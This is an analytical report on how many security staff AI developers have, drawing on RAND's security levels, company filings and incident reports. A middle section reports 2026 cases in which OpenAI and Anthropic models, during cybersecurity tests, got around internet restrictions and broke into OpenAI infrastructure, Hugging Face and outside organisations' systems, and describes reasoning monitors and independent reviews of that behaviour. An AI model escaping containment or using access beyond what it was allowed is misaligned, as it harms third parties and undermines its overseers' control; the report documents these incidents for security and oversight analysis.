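Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until he left the company in 2022. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), he recalled that he and Ben Mann were the whole team in 2022, both part-time. He said the team had since grown to "a few dozen people" under Jason Clinton and would soon double.

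The 2022 figure is first-hand. The 2024 figure is weaker, because Ladish had left more than a year earlier and noted that his comments on Anthropic reflected an outsider's understanding. If "a few dozen" meant 24 to 48 people, they would have been 8% of a company with 300 to 600 employees. The 8% that Anthropic published three months later probably included people outside the team, so if both figures are right, the company probably had more employees than that. The 2022 and 2024 figures are weak evidence of the team's size in 2026.

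Ladish's main claim, which he called an "informed guess", was that most leading developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's security scale. He thought commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5, which he guessed would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. He expected that states had already stolen weights or other important secrets, but he didn't point to a particular theft. He knew the field well, but he made these estimates while arguing for government help with security. He now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers.

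### Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, an early member of its superalignment safety research team, in spring 2024. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo about the company's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and managers, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to some board members and received a formal warning. He says OpenAI told him this warning was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

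OpenAI disputes this. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a republished New York Times article, quotes a spokesperson who said that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information, who first reported the firing, gave alleged leaking as the reason. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document that he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for feedback.

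He also said that managers told him security was their top priority but did not prioritise it when it required serious resources or trade-offs. This claim is more relevant to estimating security resources than the reason for his dismissal. He gave no headcount or budget, and no example of a measure that managers had refused to pay for. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. The two accounts could both be true, because OpenAI could have invested for years and still invested too little.

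Aschenbrenner was in a good position to see how well OpenAI protected its research secrets from its own staff. But he didn't work in the security department, so he may not have known its budget or what it was already planning to fix.

The dates are also hard to reconcile. The Times connects Aschenbrenner's account with an intrusion in early 2023, which OpenAI's executives revealed to employees that April. But he told Patel that OpenAI fired him just before he would have earned his first equity, which at most technology companies happens after a year. If OpenAI followed that practice, he joined in spring 2023 at the earliest, which leaves little or no time for him to have written a memo a few weeks before the intrusion. One of the dates may be wrong, or he may have been referring to a different incident, in which case OpenAI had another serious one that the public knows little about.

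His motives give reasons both to trust his account and to doubt it. He turned down equity worth nearly $1 million to stay free to speak, because accepting it would have meant signing a non-disclosure agreement. But he also had a grievance against OpenAI, and the attention could benefit the investment fund he was launching, which focused on artificial general intelligence.

Such agreements also skew the overall evidence, because they are more likely to silence critics than satisfied employees. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger whistleblower protections that same week, saying many of them feared retaliation. The small number of public complaints is therefore weak evidence that employees think security is adequate.

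### Later accounts from OpenAI and xAI

Reuters reported in 2026 that OpenAI employees had warned about lapses in operational security for years. Its sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge how much those people could see or why they spoke. The report still makes it harder to dismiss Aschenbrenner's complaint as one man's grievance, unless he was among the employees it describes.

Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could present his concerns to its leaders. According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), he had warned that the chatbot Grok might spread discrimination or information tied to weapons. These concerns are about safety rather than security, so even if a court accepts everything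 he says, the case will reveal little about how many people protect xAI's systems.

### What outsiders obtained

The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI shows that a thief can learn about a developer's technology without getting access to its model weights. According to The Star, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so stronger protection for the weights would not have prevented this theft.

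OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did, because two people spoke to the Times anonymously. A year without announced intrusions is therefore poor evidence that none took place. The intrusion is also little help in estimating OpenAI's security headcount, since the Times article doesn't explain how the hacker got in or how the company noticed.

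A leak at xAI is a little more revealing. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee had published a private key on the code-sharing site GitHub. For two months, anyone who found the key could have used xAI's unreleased models, including some that the company had apparently adapted to internal data from Elon Musk's other businesses. An outside consultant was the first to publicise the leak. Software can search public code for a company's keys, so xAI either lacked such a check or failed to act on it in time. A shortage of security staff might explain this, but a single engineer could run one, so even a small team could have prevented most of the exposure.

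In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, within days of its limited release. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that the group got in through a system linked to a contractor, and that Anthropic was investigating. Using a model is far less serious than copying its weights. If the report is right, the weak point was at the contractor rather than inside Anthropic.

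### Models that reached outside systems during tests

Several of the 2026 incidents began with a developer's own models rather than an outside attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during cybersecurity tests in July, models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

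An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how serious the problem was. OpenAI also had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but hadn't applied it to these tests. The company believes the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

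A larger team might not have prevented this, because somebody had already noticed the behaviour and the monitoring software already existed. OpenAI mainly needed to get the warning to the right people and use the software more widely. But employees may not have had time to do either, and OpenAI responded in part by moving staff to security, safety and alignment. This fits Reuters's report of a large reassignment in August, although OpenAI gave no number and may have meant a different group. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

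Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

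A month later Anthropic wrote that its internal security posture "was not a contributing factor". This is reasonable in a narrow sense, because the partner's test environment had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, and the models didn't need to break out of anything.

But in the same post, Anthropic calls the incidents "a failure of operational security". It acknowledged that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, and that its hardening work in the spring had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Whether its security contributed to the incidents therefore depends on whether security includes checking a supplier's test environment, which would probably count as security-adjacent work. Anthropic's statement is some evidence about the defences around its internal systems, but not about whether it had enough people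 for security work more broadly.

A separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute is even weaker evidence about Anthropic's staffing, because the institute ran the test itself and deliberately gave the model internet access.

### What the independent reviewers examined

Outside researchers examined the OpenAI incident, but they studied the models rather than the security department. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Models compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after that, and those events would have been more useful for judging its security team. OpenAI also worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its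 understanding of the incident, but it published the technical findings itself.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic promises wide access, including to records from outside the period when the incidents occurred. No results appear to be public yet.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different Anthropic document for METR, under terms that let the company redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company vetoed a review, the public might never know that the review existed.

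METR expects different terms in future, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic has since given METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees. Someone with that access could probably find out roughly how many people work on security. But a reviewer who depends on a company's cooperation may hesitate to publish a number that would embarrass it.

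### Why a better security team may report more incidents

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many attacks it faces, how many succeed, how many of those it detects, and how many it discloses. Suppose two developers each face 100 serious attacks in a year. At the first, which has a small security team, 20 succeed, and the company detects two and discloses one. At the second, which has a large team, five succeed, and the company detects four and discloses two. The second company suffers a quarter as many successful attacks but reports twice as many incidents.

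Anthropic's count of such incidents in its tests rose from zero to four because it searched its records, though its security had not become worse. It knew of none before 23 July 2026, when it began a review that covered 141,006 test runs, and it found three within a day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed and staff discovered while preparing records for METR.

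The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found no further cases of similar or greater severity. At one minute per record, one person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to read the flagged records. A company's ability to detect incidents can therefore depend more on its software than on the size of its security team.

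When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, the first two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so their reported incidents would have shown no problem. Ladish says that most of the targets in leaked National Security Agency records never appear in public disclosures, and infers that most state attacks go undetected.

Incidents can also increase security spending. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its investment in security. If developers respond the same way, those with the most known incidents may also have recently hired the most security staff.

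It is more informative to ask who discovered an incident and how long that took.

| Incident | Who discovered it | Time until discovery | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forum, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Press report, 15 months after staff were told |
| xAI's key, 2025 | Outsiders publicised it | About two months | A consultant's post |
| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | OpenAI, through a security alert | Nearly eight weeks after the first unintended internet access | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
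| Anthropic's first three cases, 2026 | Anthropic, in a review | Up to nearly four months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth case, 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About seven months | Anthropic |

Even these delays are hard to compare. Anthropic took longest to find its January case, but it only began looking for that kind of problem in July. xAI's two-month delay is arguably worse, because leaked keys are a familiar problem and easy to search for automatically.

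For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Someone must therefore be on call at all hours. If OpenAI published how often it met the 30-minute limit, outsiders could judge whether it had enough people to respond.

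## What do outside analysts think adequate security would take?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study behind the SL1 to SL5 scale, gives the most detailed public answer to how much security is enough. It describes the defences a developer would need against each kind of attacker, and for some levels it suggests a minimum team size. It does not estimate any developer's actual security staff or budget.

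### How RAND built the scale

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and the rest included government security specialists and experts on insider threats. They also looked for records of real attacks, and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting software that a company hasn't updated.

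The experts then judged how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only basic defences. They used a five-point scale, on which 1 means a chance of up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%. The study assigns each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the method that the defence should stop. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 for crime syndicates and insiders, so programmes against insider threats first appear at SL3.

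These scores are for a single attempt, but the study estimates that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 67%.

The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers chose values near the centre of opinion instead of calculating averages. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers and basic defences but disagreed about states. Some thought SL3 defences would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's most important operations. The study's defences against states are therefore a compromise between views that imply very different budgets.

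### Attackers and the teams to stop them

Nevo and colleagues define each class of attacker by the people, time and money behind one operation. An appendix describes the security team a developer should have at each level.

| Level | Attackers | Time they spend | Their budget, up to | Developer's security team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited skills | Days | $1,000 | May be one person |
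| SL2 | One capable person | Weeks | $10,000 | A qualified team, in-house or external, on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Ten experienced people, or an insider | Months | $1 million | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger |
| SL4 | 100 people | A year | $10 million | About 100 people or more |
| SL5 | 1,000 people | Years | $1 billion | No figure |

The attackers' budgets are a poor guide to what a defender should spend. At SL4, the attacker has $10 million to fund 100 people for a year, or $100,000 each, much less than OpenAI offers a security engineer. The $10 million leaves out the tools and access that a state built up earlier and can reuse in many operations. A defender also has to pay for protection against every method of attack.

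The team sizes are more useful, although the study doesn't show how they were derived. SL3 requires 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is greater. SL4 requires about 100 people, but each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it, so the 5% rule requires more than that at a company with over 2,000 employees. The invented firm of 5,000 would need at least 250 people for either level. Its corporate count of 250 just meets that requirement, but its core team of 150 does not.

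At a company of that size, moving from SL3 to SL4 depends more on who is in the security team and how much power it has than on headcount. SL4 calls for at least ten people with hands-on experience of capable state attackers, compared with one at SL3. It also calls for staff who can discover serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and for a security team that can veto product and network decisions. A developer with 300 security staff could meet the minimum team size for SL4 and still lack most of these.

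RAND's 5% matches the lower end of the range Anthropic expected to need for ASL-3, the standard closest to SL3. RAND published its figure a few months earlier and thanked Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, for his contributions to the study. Anthropic may have borrowed the figure from RAND, or RAND may have based it partly on what companies like Anthropic were already doing. The match is therefore weak evidence that 5% is right.

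### From SL3 to a number of staff

We can test the figure of 250 by estimating the work SL3 would require at the invented firm. We assume the firm keeps its weights in two data centres and each employee works 1,750 hours a year, so staffing one post around the clock takes five people. RAND would allow at most 100 people to run code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. If these groups are full and don't overlap, 170 people have access.

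| Task in RAND's benchmark | Assumption about the firm | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep the premises for intruders every hour | One guard always on duty at each data centre | 10 |
| Respond to breaches at any hour | One analyst always on shift | 5 |
| Search for unauthorised devices every month | Two people for a week at each data centre | 1 |
| Check a sample of work involving the weights | 20 sessions a week for each person with access; staff check 10%, at 15 minutes each | 2.5 |
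| Review sensitive actions before they take effect | 200 a week, at 30 minutes each | 3 |
| Screen people with access every six months | Ten hours per person each time | 2 |
| Test the defences continuously | A team of six | 6 |
| Total | | About 30 |

Everything in the middle column is an assumption. The team of six is the least reliable, as it isn't based on any calculation. RAND also gives its hourly and monthly intervals only as examples.

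These tasks take about 30 of RAND's 250 people. The other 220 would have to do work that is harder to count, such as building restricted interfaces to the weights, installing updates, managing 5,000 employees' permissions and checking suppliers. The firm needs 100 people for SL3 if that work takes 70, and about the 250 given by RAND's rule if it takes 220. The study doesn't contain enough detail to choose between these figures.

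RAND's rule also depends on the total number of employees, while most tasks in the table depend on how many data centres the firm has and how many people can reach the weights. If the firm hired 1,000 salespeople, it would need 50 more security staff under RAND's rule but none according to the table. The right number is probably in between, since each salesperson has a laptop and an account that an intruder could use.

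At the loaded costs used earlier, $350,000 to $1.2 million per person, 100 security staff would cost $35 million to $120 million a year, and 250 would cost $88 million to $300 million. Estimated staff costs for the same firm at the same security level can therefore differ almost ninefold, excluding hardware.

### How long would the highest level take?

In their RAND report, Nevo and colleagues list eight urgent measures, including limiting who can access the weights, keeping copies on fewer systems, and hiring outsiders to stage realistic attacks. They thought a developer could complete most of these within about a year if it made them a priority. Critical defences against the most capable states might take around five years, until about 2029. The report doesn't give a timetable for each security level.

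RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" considered SL5, its highest security level, impossible in 2024, partly because some of the equipment didn't exist. For example, SL5 would need a sealed device that holds the weights and answers queries but has no way to release the weights.

The SL5 Task Force hopes to move faster. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and chip suppliers. Lisa Thiergart, one of its leaders, said in her May 2025 talk *Security* that the group wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. The option would not protect a developer unless it also paid for the system and accepted slower research. Nevo has separately proposed a national sprint towards SL5.

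Thiergart and her co-leader, Philip Reiner, also helped write *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which came out in May 2026. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop includes three talks: one on this work, one on a RAND standard for SL3, and one on a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The SL3 standard may be more useful for estimating staff, since more companies could plausibly meet it soon. If it specifies how often people must carry out each check, outsiders will need fewer assumptions than the table above required.

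*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts security levels for the leading American and Chinese projects, which it calls OpenBrain and DeepCent. It predicts that OpenBrain will reach SL5 by December 2027, with AI systems speeding up progress by doing much of the security work. The forecast isn't evidence of the security any real developer had in 2025 or has now. Its date looks early, since in February 2026 Anthropic still cited RAND's view that SL5 was out of reach. But if AI does take over much of the work, a developer might reach SL5 with far fewer security staff than present methods would need.

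### Need, promises and practice

In July 2026 RAND published a separate five-level scale for protecting training methods, based on discussions with experts, existing literature and an analysis of gaps. One developer can reasonably have different security levels for its weights and its methods. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Protecting methods requires suitable protection for the weights plus further measures, so an estimate based on weights alone will be too low for a company that wants to protect both.

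At the two highest levels, those further measures could include isolated offices, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. According to the study, these would interfere with daily work more than protecting weights does. The study's only statement about actual practice is that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

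The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which examines gaps in existing standards, warns that monitoring methods from ordinary company networks may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems. It also says that the cost of lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to contain an intrusion. Anthropic's computing cost about $2.6 million an hour in the second quarter of 2026. Stopping a tenth of it for a day to investigate an alert would have left about $6 million of computing idle, enough to pay 17 security staff $350,000 each for a year. A security team therefore needs authority as well as people, or managers may overrule it when an investigation becomes expensive.

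Another RAND study looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors make companies follow security standards. It identified four elements of a working system: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The security levels provide requirements, but without checks, outsiders can't tell whether a developer meets them.

| Work | What it measures | Evidence |
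|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues | Need, with brief remarks on practice | 32 interviews and records of real attacks |
| RAND on training methods | Need | Experts, literature and a gap analysis |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Need | Expert work on requirements for data centres |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Gaps in standards | Existing data centre standards |
| Dean | Expected future practice | The forecaster's judgement |
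| METR on safety frameworks | Promises | 12 companies' published policies |

Outside ratings compare companies directly. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. But a company could earn a good overall safety grade while protecting its model weights poorly. To the extent that a rating relies on published policies and companies' own answers, it also reflects promises and openness more than practice. A letter grade also can't be converted into a number of security staff.

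### Do developers fall far short?

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. That guess has some support from Nevo and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that frontier developers had not yet fully carried out the eight urgent measures. They were well placed to judge, because they had interviewed senior security staff at such companies. But they didn't say which companies lacked which measures, and their judgement is now more than two years old. Since then, Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and OpenAI has hired outside attackers, so both have made at least some progress on the measures.

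Thiergart's remark about weights on researchers' laptops is a more specific reason for concern, because SL2 requires a company to keep weights only on servers. A developer that allowed weights on laptops would have failed SL2 no matter how many security staff it employed. But she was speaking about the industry in general, so outsiders can't use the remark to rate any one company.

Nevo and colleagues accept that developers have information about their security that they can't responsibly publish, and that a company may reach the same protection by a different route from the benchmark. This is a good reason not to assign a company a level from outside, but not a reason to think that its unpublished controls are strong. The absence of known thefts by states is no reason to think so either, since many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks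 they knew about had never become public.

The reply that outsiders cannot see a developer's controls is much more convincing for SL3 than for SL5. A developer could meet SL3 without anyone outside noticing, because that level relies mostly on internal rules, software and testing. SL5 required equipment that nobody had built in 2024, so critics could say, without seeing any company's controls, that every developer fell short of it.

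A system's design can matter more than the size of the security team. RAND's suggestions for SL3 include letting researchers run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but limiting how much data can leave it. With a quota of one gigabyte a month, a researcher would need 83 years to copy out a one-terabyte model. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts in RAND's example would need 20 months.

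RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model may be only a tenth of its full size, which an intruder could copy in two months. Cutting the number of accounts from 50 to five would bring that back to 20 months without any new hires. Hiring ten more analysts might help the company notice the theft sooner, but it wouldn't slow the copying.

Limits of this kind still take skilled engineers to build, and some of RAND's experts thought the limits would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate work. Staff also have to keep looking for copies of the weights elsewhere in the company, because an intruder who finds one on an ordinary server can bypass the limit.

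## How do developers in the United States, Europe and China differ?

How many security staff a developer has depends more on who owns it than on where it is based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are independent, so each has to hire or buy nearly all of its own protection. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent build their models inside groups that already had large security departments. Most regions have both kinds of company. DeepMind, for example, is based in London but relies on an American parent.

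A developer's country matters more for what outsiders can find out. Most of the evidence below on Chinese developers comes from English-language sources, including the English versions of Hong Kong filings, rather than from a search of Chinese job boards or official registers. Gaps in this evidence are therefore a weak sign that Chinese developers invest little in security.

### How to count a shared security department

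Suppose a technology group has 3,000 people in a central security department and another 40 security staff in its AI unit. Counting only the 40 leaves out the central staff who watch the AI unit's networks, while counting all 3,040 includes people who protect email and online shopping.

The group could divide the central department in proportion to staff. The AI unit has 2.5% of the employees, so it would get 75 of the 3,000, for a total of 115. But if the unit uses 30% of the group's computing, dividing by computing would give it 900, for a total of 940. Both methods are defensible, but the second gives a total about eight times as large.

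A more useful measure is the number of security staff the AI unit would need if the group sold it. The unit would have to set up its own round-the-clock watch, compliance team and laptop support, and under RAND's 5% rule for SL3 it would need about 250 people. That number is comparable with Anthropic's. If the group closed the AI unit instead, it might be able to cut little more than 40 security staff, because the central watch would carry on as before. This second number is better for estimating what the group spends on security because of AI.

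Sharing a security department can make an AI unit safer, since it gets specialists whom a start-up would struggle to hire. But the group in this example has 40 times as many employees as its AI unit, and an intruder who steals any one of their passwords may be able to get from an unrelated product into the AI systems. The central department may also have more urgent problems than protecting model weights, such as fraud.

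Security staff at Alibaba and Tencent are even harder to count because both companies also run clouds that other AI developers use. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, an analysis of the two Chinese developers' listing documents, reports that Tencent had invested in Zhipu and that subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba were major investors in MiniMax. Alibaba is also one of MiniMax's largest suppliers. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions*, published in August 2026, announced changes to the yearly spending limits in its cloud agreement with Alibaba. A guard at an Alibaba data centre may therefore protect both Alibaba's and MiniMax's models, but would appear only on Alibaba's payroll.

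MiniMax also has to keep its secrets from a supplier that is both a shareholder and a competitor. Anthropic is in a similar position with Google, so this problem isn't unique to China.

### Mistral

Mistral, the leading independent developer in Europe, is smaller than Anthropic and has no parent company with a security department to draw on. It doesn't appear to have published a security headcount or budget, and METR's comparison of 12 companies' safety frameworks doesn't include one from Mistral. It signed the EU's code of practice, but the security details the code requires go mainly to the AI Office.

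Mistral releases many of its models' weights openly and keeps others for paying customers, some of whom run them on their own machines. It therefore has fewer secret weights to guard than Anthropic, but less control over the copies that customers hold. If Mistral had a smaller share of its staff working on security than Anthropic, that alone wouldn't show that it was neglecting security.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax tell investors

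The best public evidence on staffing at Chinese developers comes from Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, reports its finances under its formal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The table combines figures from its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It converts yuan at 7.1 to the dollar, and the last four rows are calculations rather than company figures.

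| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at the end of 2025 | 415 full-time | 1,094 permanent |
| Total pay in 2025, including shares | $84 million | $192 million |
| Average pay per employee | $203,000 | $176,000 |
| Security staff needed under RAND's SL3 rule | 24 | 55 |
| Yearly cost of that team at average pay | $4.9 million | $9.7 million |
| That cost as a share of operating costs | 1.2% | 1.5% |

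Neither company gives the number of people who work on security. MiniMax does break down its workforce by sex, age and region, the categories in Hong Kong's reporting rules. That makes it more open about its workforce than OpenAI, which has made no such public filing. Chinese developers are not always more secretive, and how much a company discloses may depend more on whether it is publicly listed than on its nationality.

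The prospectuses that the two companies published before selling shares give one breakdown of staff by function, the share working in research and development. Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that this share was nearly 74% of MiniMax's 385 employees in September 2025. Zhitongcaijing's *Smart Spectrum Report* (2025) also gives 74% for Zhipu. That leaves about 100 people at MiniMax for all other work, and about 280 at Zhipu if its share was the same at the end of the year.

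Those remainders are not upper limits on security staff, because a developer could easily count an engineer who builds access controls for a training system as research and development staff. Even if the remainders included every security employee, they would be poor estimates because they also include sales, finance, law and administration.

RAND's rule gives how many people the companies would need for SL3, not how many they have. MiniMax would need a security team equal to 5.8% of its staff, because RAND's minimum of two dozen people applies to small companies. Either company could probably afford the team. MiniMax had about $1.05 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2025, so spending $4.9 million a year on the team would have used less than 0.5% of that annually. But it might struggle to hire them, since security engineers with the right experience may cost more than the average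 employee and have other offers.

Comparing security budgets in dollars can mislead, because a Chinese developer could spend far less than an American one and employ just as many security staff. Anthropic's personnel costs come to about $1.2 million per employee per year, roughly six times MiniMax's average and seven times Zhipu's. If security staff cost as much as the average employee at each company, $10 million would pay for about eight people at Anthropic, 49 at MiniMax and 57 at Zhipu.

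MiniMax describes its security measures in general terms. It has data protection officers, trains its employees, encrypts data, controls access, logs staff activity in its systems, and makes backups. It also vets its cloud suppliers and stores the personal data of users in mainland China separately from that of users abroad. It reported no material data breaches in 2025. For its listing, it obtained legal opinions on its data handling in China, the United States and Singapore. This shows that it spent money on compliance, but not how much it spent on security.

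Most of these measures concern personal data, and the security section of the report doesn't discuss theft of model weights. A company could protect its weights well without mentioning it, since Hong Kong's rules don't require companies to disclose it. The list of senior managers has four names: the founder, the president and the heads of language-model and visual-model research. If MiniMax has a security chief, that person ranks below them. This is weak evidence about how much influence security has at MiniMax, and it doesn't show how large the security team is.

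Zhipu's results announcement doesn't describe security controls, but that is no sign of neglect, because the announcement is a financial document. The controls would more naturally appear in the company's first environmental, social and governance report, which came out in April 2026 according to Public Technologies' *Knowledge Atlas Technology publishes 2025 ESG report* (2026).

MiniMax and Zhipu both rely on other companies' data centres. ChinaTalk found that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and that Zhipu's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud providers. Zhipu's capital spending fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025, which the company attributes mainly to buying more of its computing as a service instead of leasing equipment. With that change, the supplier employs more of the people who guard buildings and replace faulty machines. Zhipu's own security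 headcount could therefore have stayed low without any loss of protection. But Zhipu also changes suppliers often, and someone has to check the security of each new one.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the word *anquan*

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, were still private when Zhipu and MiniMax listed, and had published no comparable accounts. Job postings would be the next best source. The method used earlier for OpenAI should work for any company that labels its openings by team, but Chinese developers recruit largely through Chinese-language sites. No English-language count of their security openings appears to exist, so English sources don't show even roughly how many security engineers DeepSeek is hiring.

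Security staff at Chinese developers are hard to count by keyword because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the usual terms for network security, data security and content safety, and content safety includes removing illegal or unsuitable material. A search for *anquan* would therefore mix people who keep out intruders with people who review what a chatbot writes. The second group may be large, because Chinese law makes companies responsible for what their chatbots produce.

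English versions of Chinese documents can preserve the confusion. MiniMax uses the heading "Product Full Lifecycle Security Management" for a passage that is largely about preventing improper content. Under the definitions used for the invented firm, people who do that work belong only in the all-in count, if anywhere. Some of them may not be MiniMax employees, because the company also outsources content moderation, according to ChinaTalk.

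Published safety frameworks provide little help in comparing the three regions. None of the 12 companies in METR's comparison of frameworks is Chinese. ChinaTalk reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks and to invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from outside attackers and insiders. The promise to invest specified no amount, so Zhipu could keep it with a security team of almost any size.

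### Protection arranged by the state

Some protection in China comes from rules that cost developers little. The cybersecurity grading scheme, officially the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, sorts computer systems into five grades by how much harm an attack on them could do to the public or national security. The company that runs a system proposes its grade and, from grade 2 upwards, must register the system with the police. At grade 3, a licensed assessor must also test the system every year.

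The national standard for grade 3 requires at least one full-time security administrator who has no other job. Few security rules set any minimum number of staff, but a minimum of one doesn't help estimate the security headcount of a developer with hundreds of employees. Zhipu pays for the assessor and for fixing any problems the test finds, but both costs are probably small compared with its research and development spending, which was 3.2 billion yuan in 2025.

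A grade, like the certificates that American developers hold, covers only a particular system, which may not be the research cluster. Registration also gives the police information about the system, so the scheme does not protect against the Chinese state.

Zhipu has a commercial reason to comply. According to ChinaTalk, telecommunications companies and other public-sector clients provided 43% of its revenue from models installed on customers' premises in the first nine months of 2025. Such customers are likely to ask about grading. Companies usually publish evidence of their grades in Chinese, if at all, so finding none in English-language sources is very weak evidence that a company has no grade.

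Travel limits cost a company even less. Press reports in early 2025 said that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. It isn't clear how many people these limits covered or whether they still apply. Such limits make it harder for a foreign agency to recruit a researcher at a conference or search a laptop at a border. Employees bear most of the burden, although a company may lose recruits who want to travel.

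RAND's strictest measures for protecting training methods include travel limits, which a Chinese developer could have in place without hiring any security engineers. Travel limits don't prevent break-ins over the internet, however, and DeepSeek had a serious weakness in its defenses against those.

### The open database at DeepSeek

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's systems were visible from the internet. They found about 30 web addresses, most of which looked harmless. Within minutes of starting, they had also found two less common ways of connecting to those machines that led to a database with no password.

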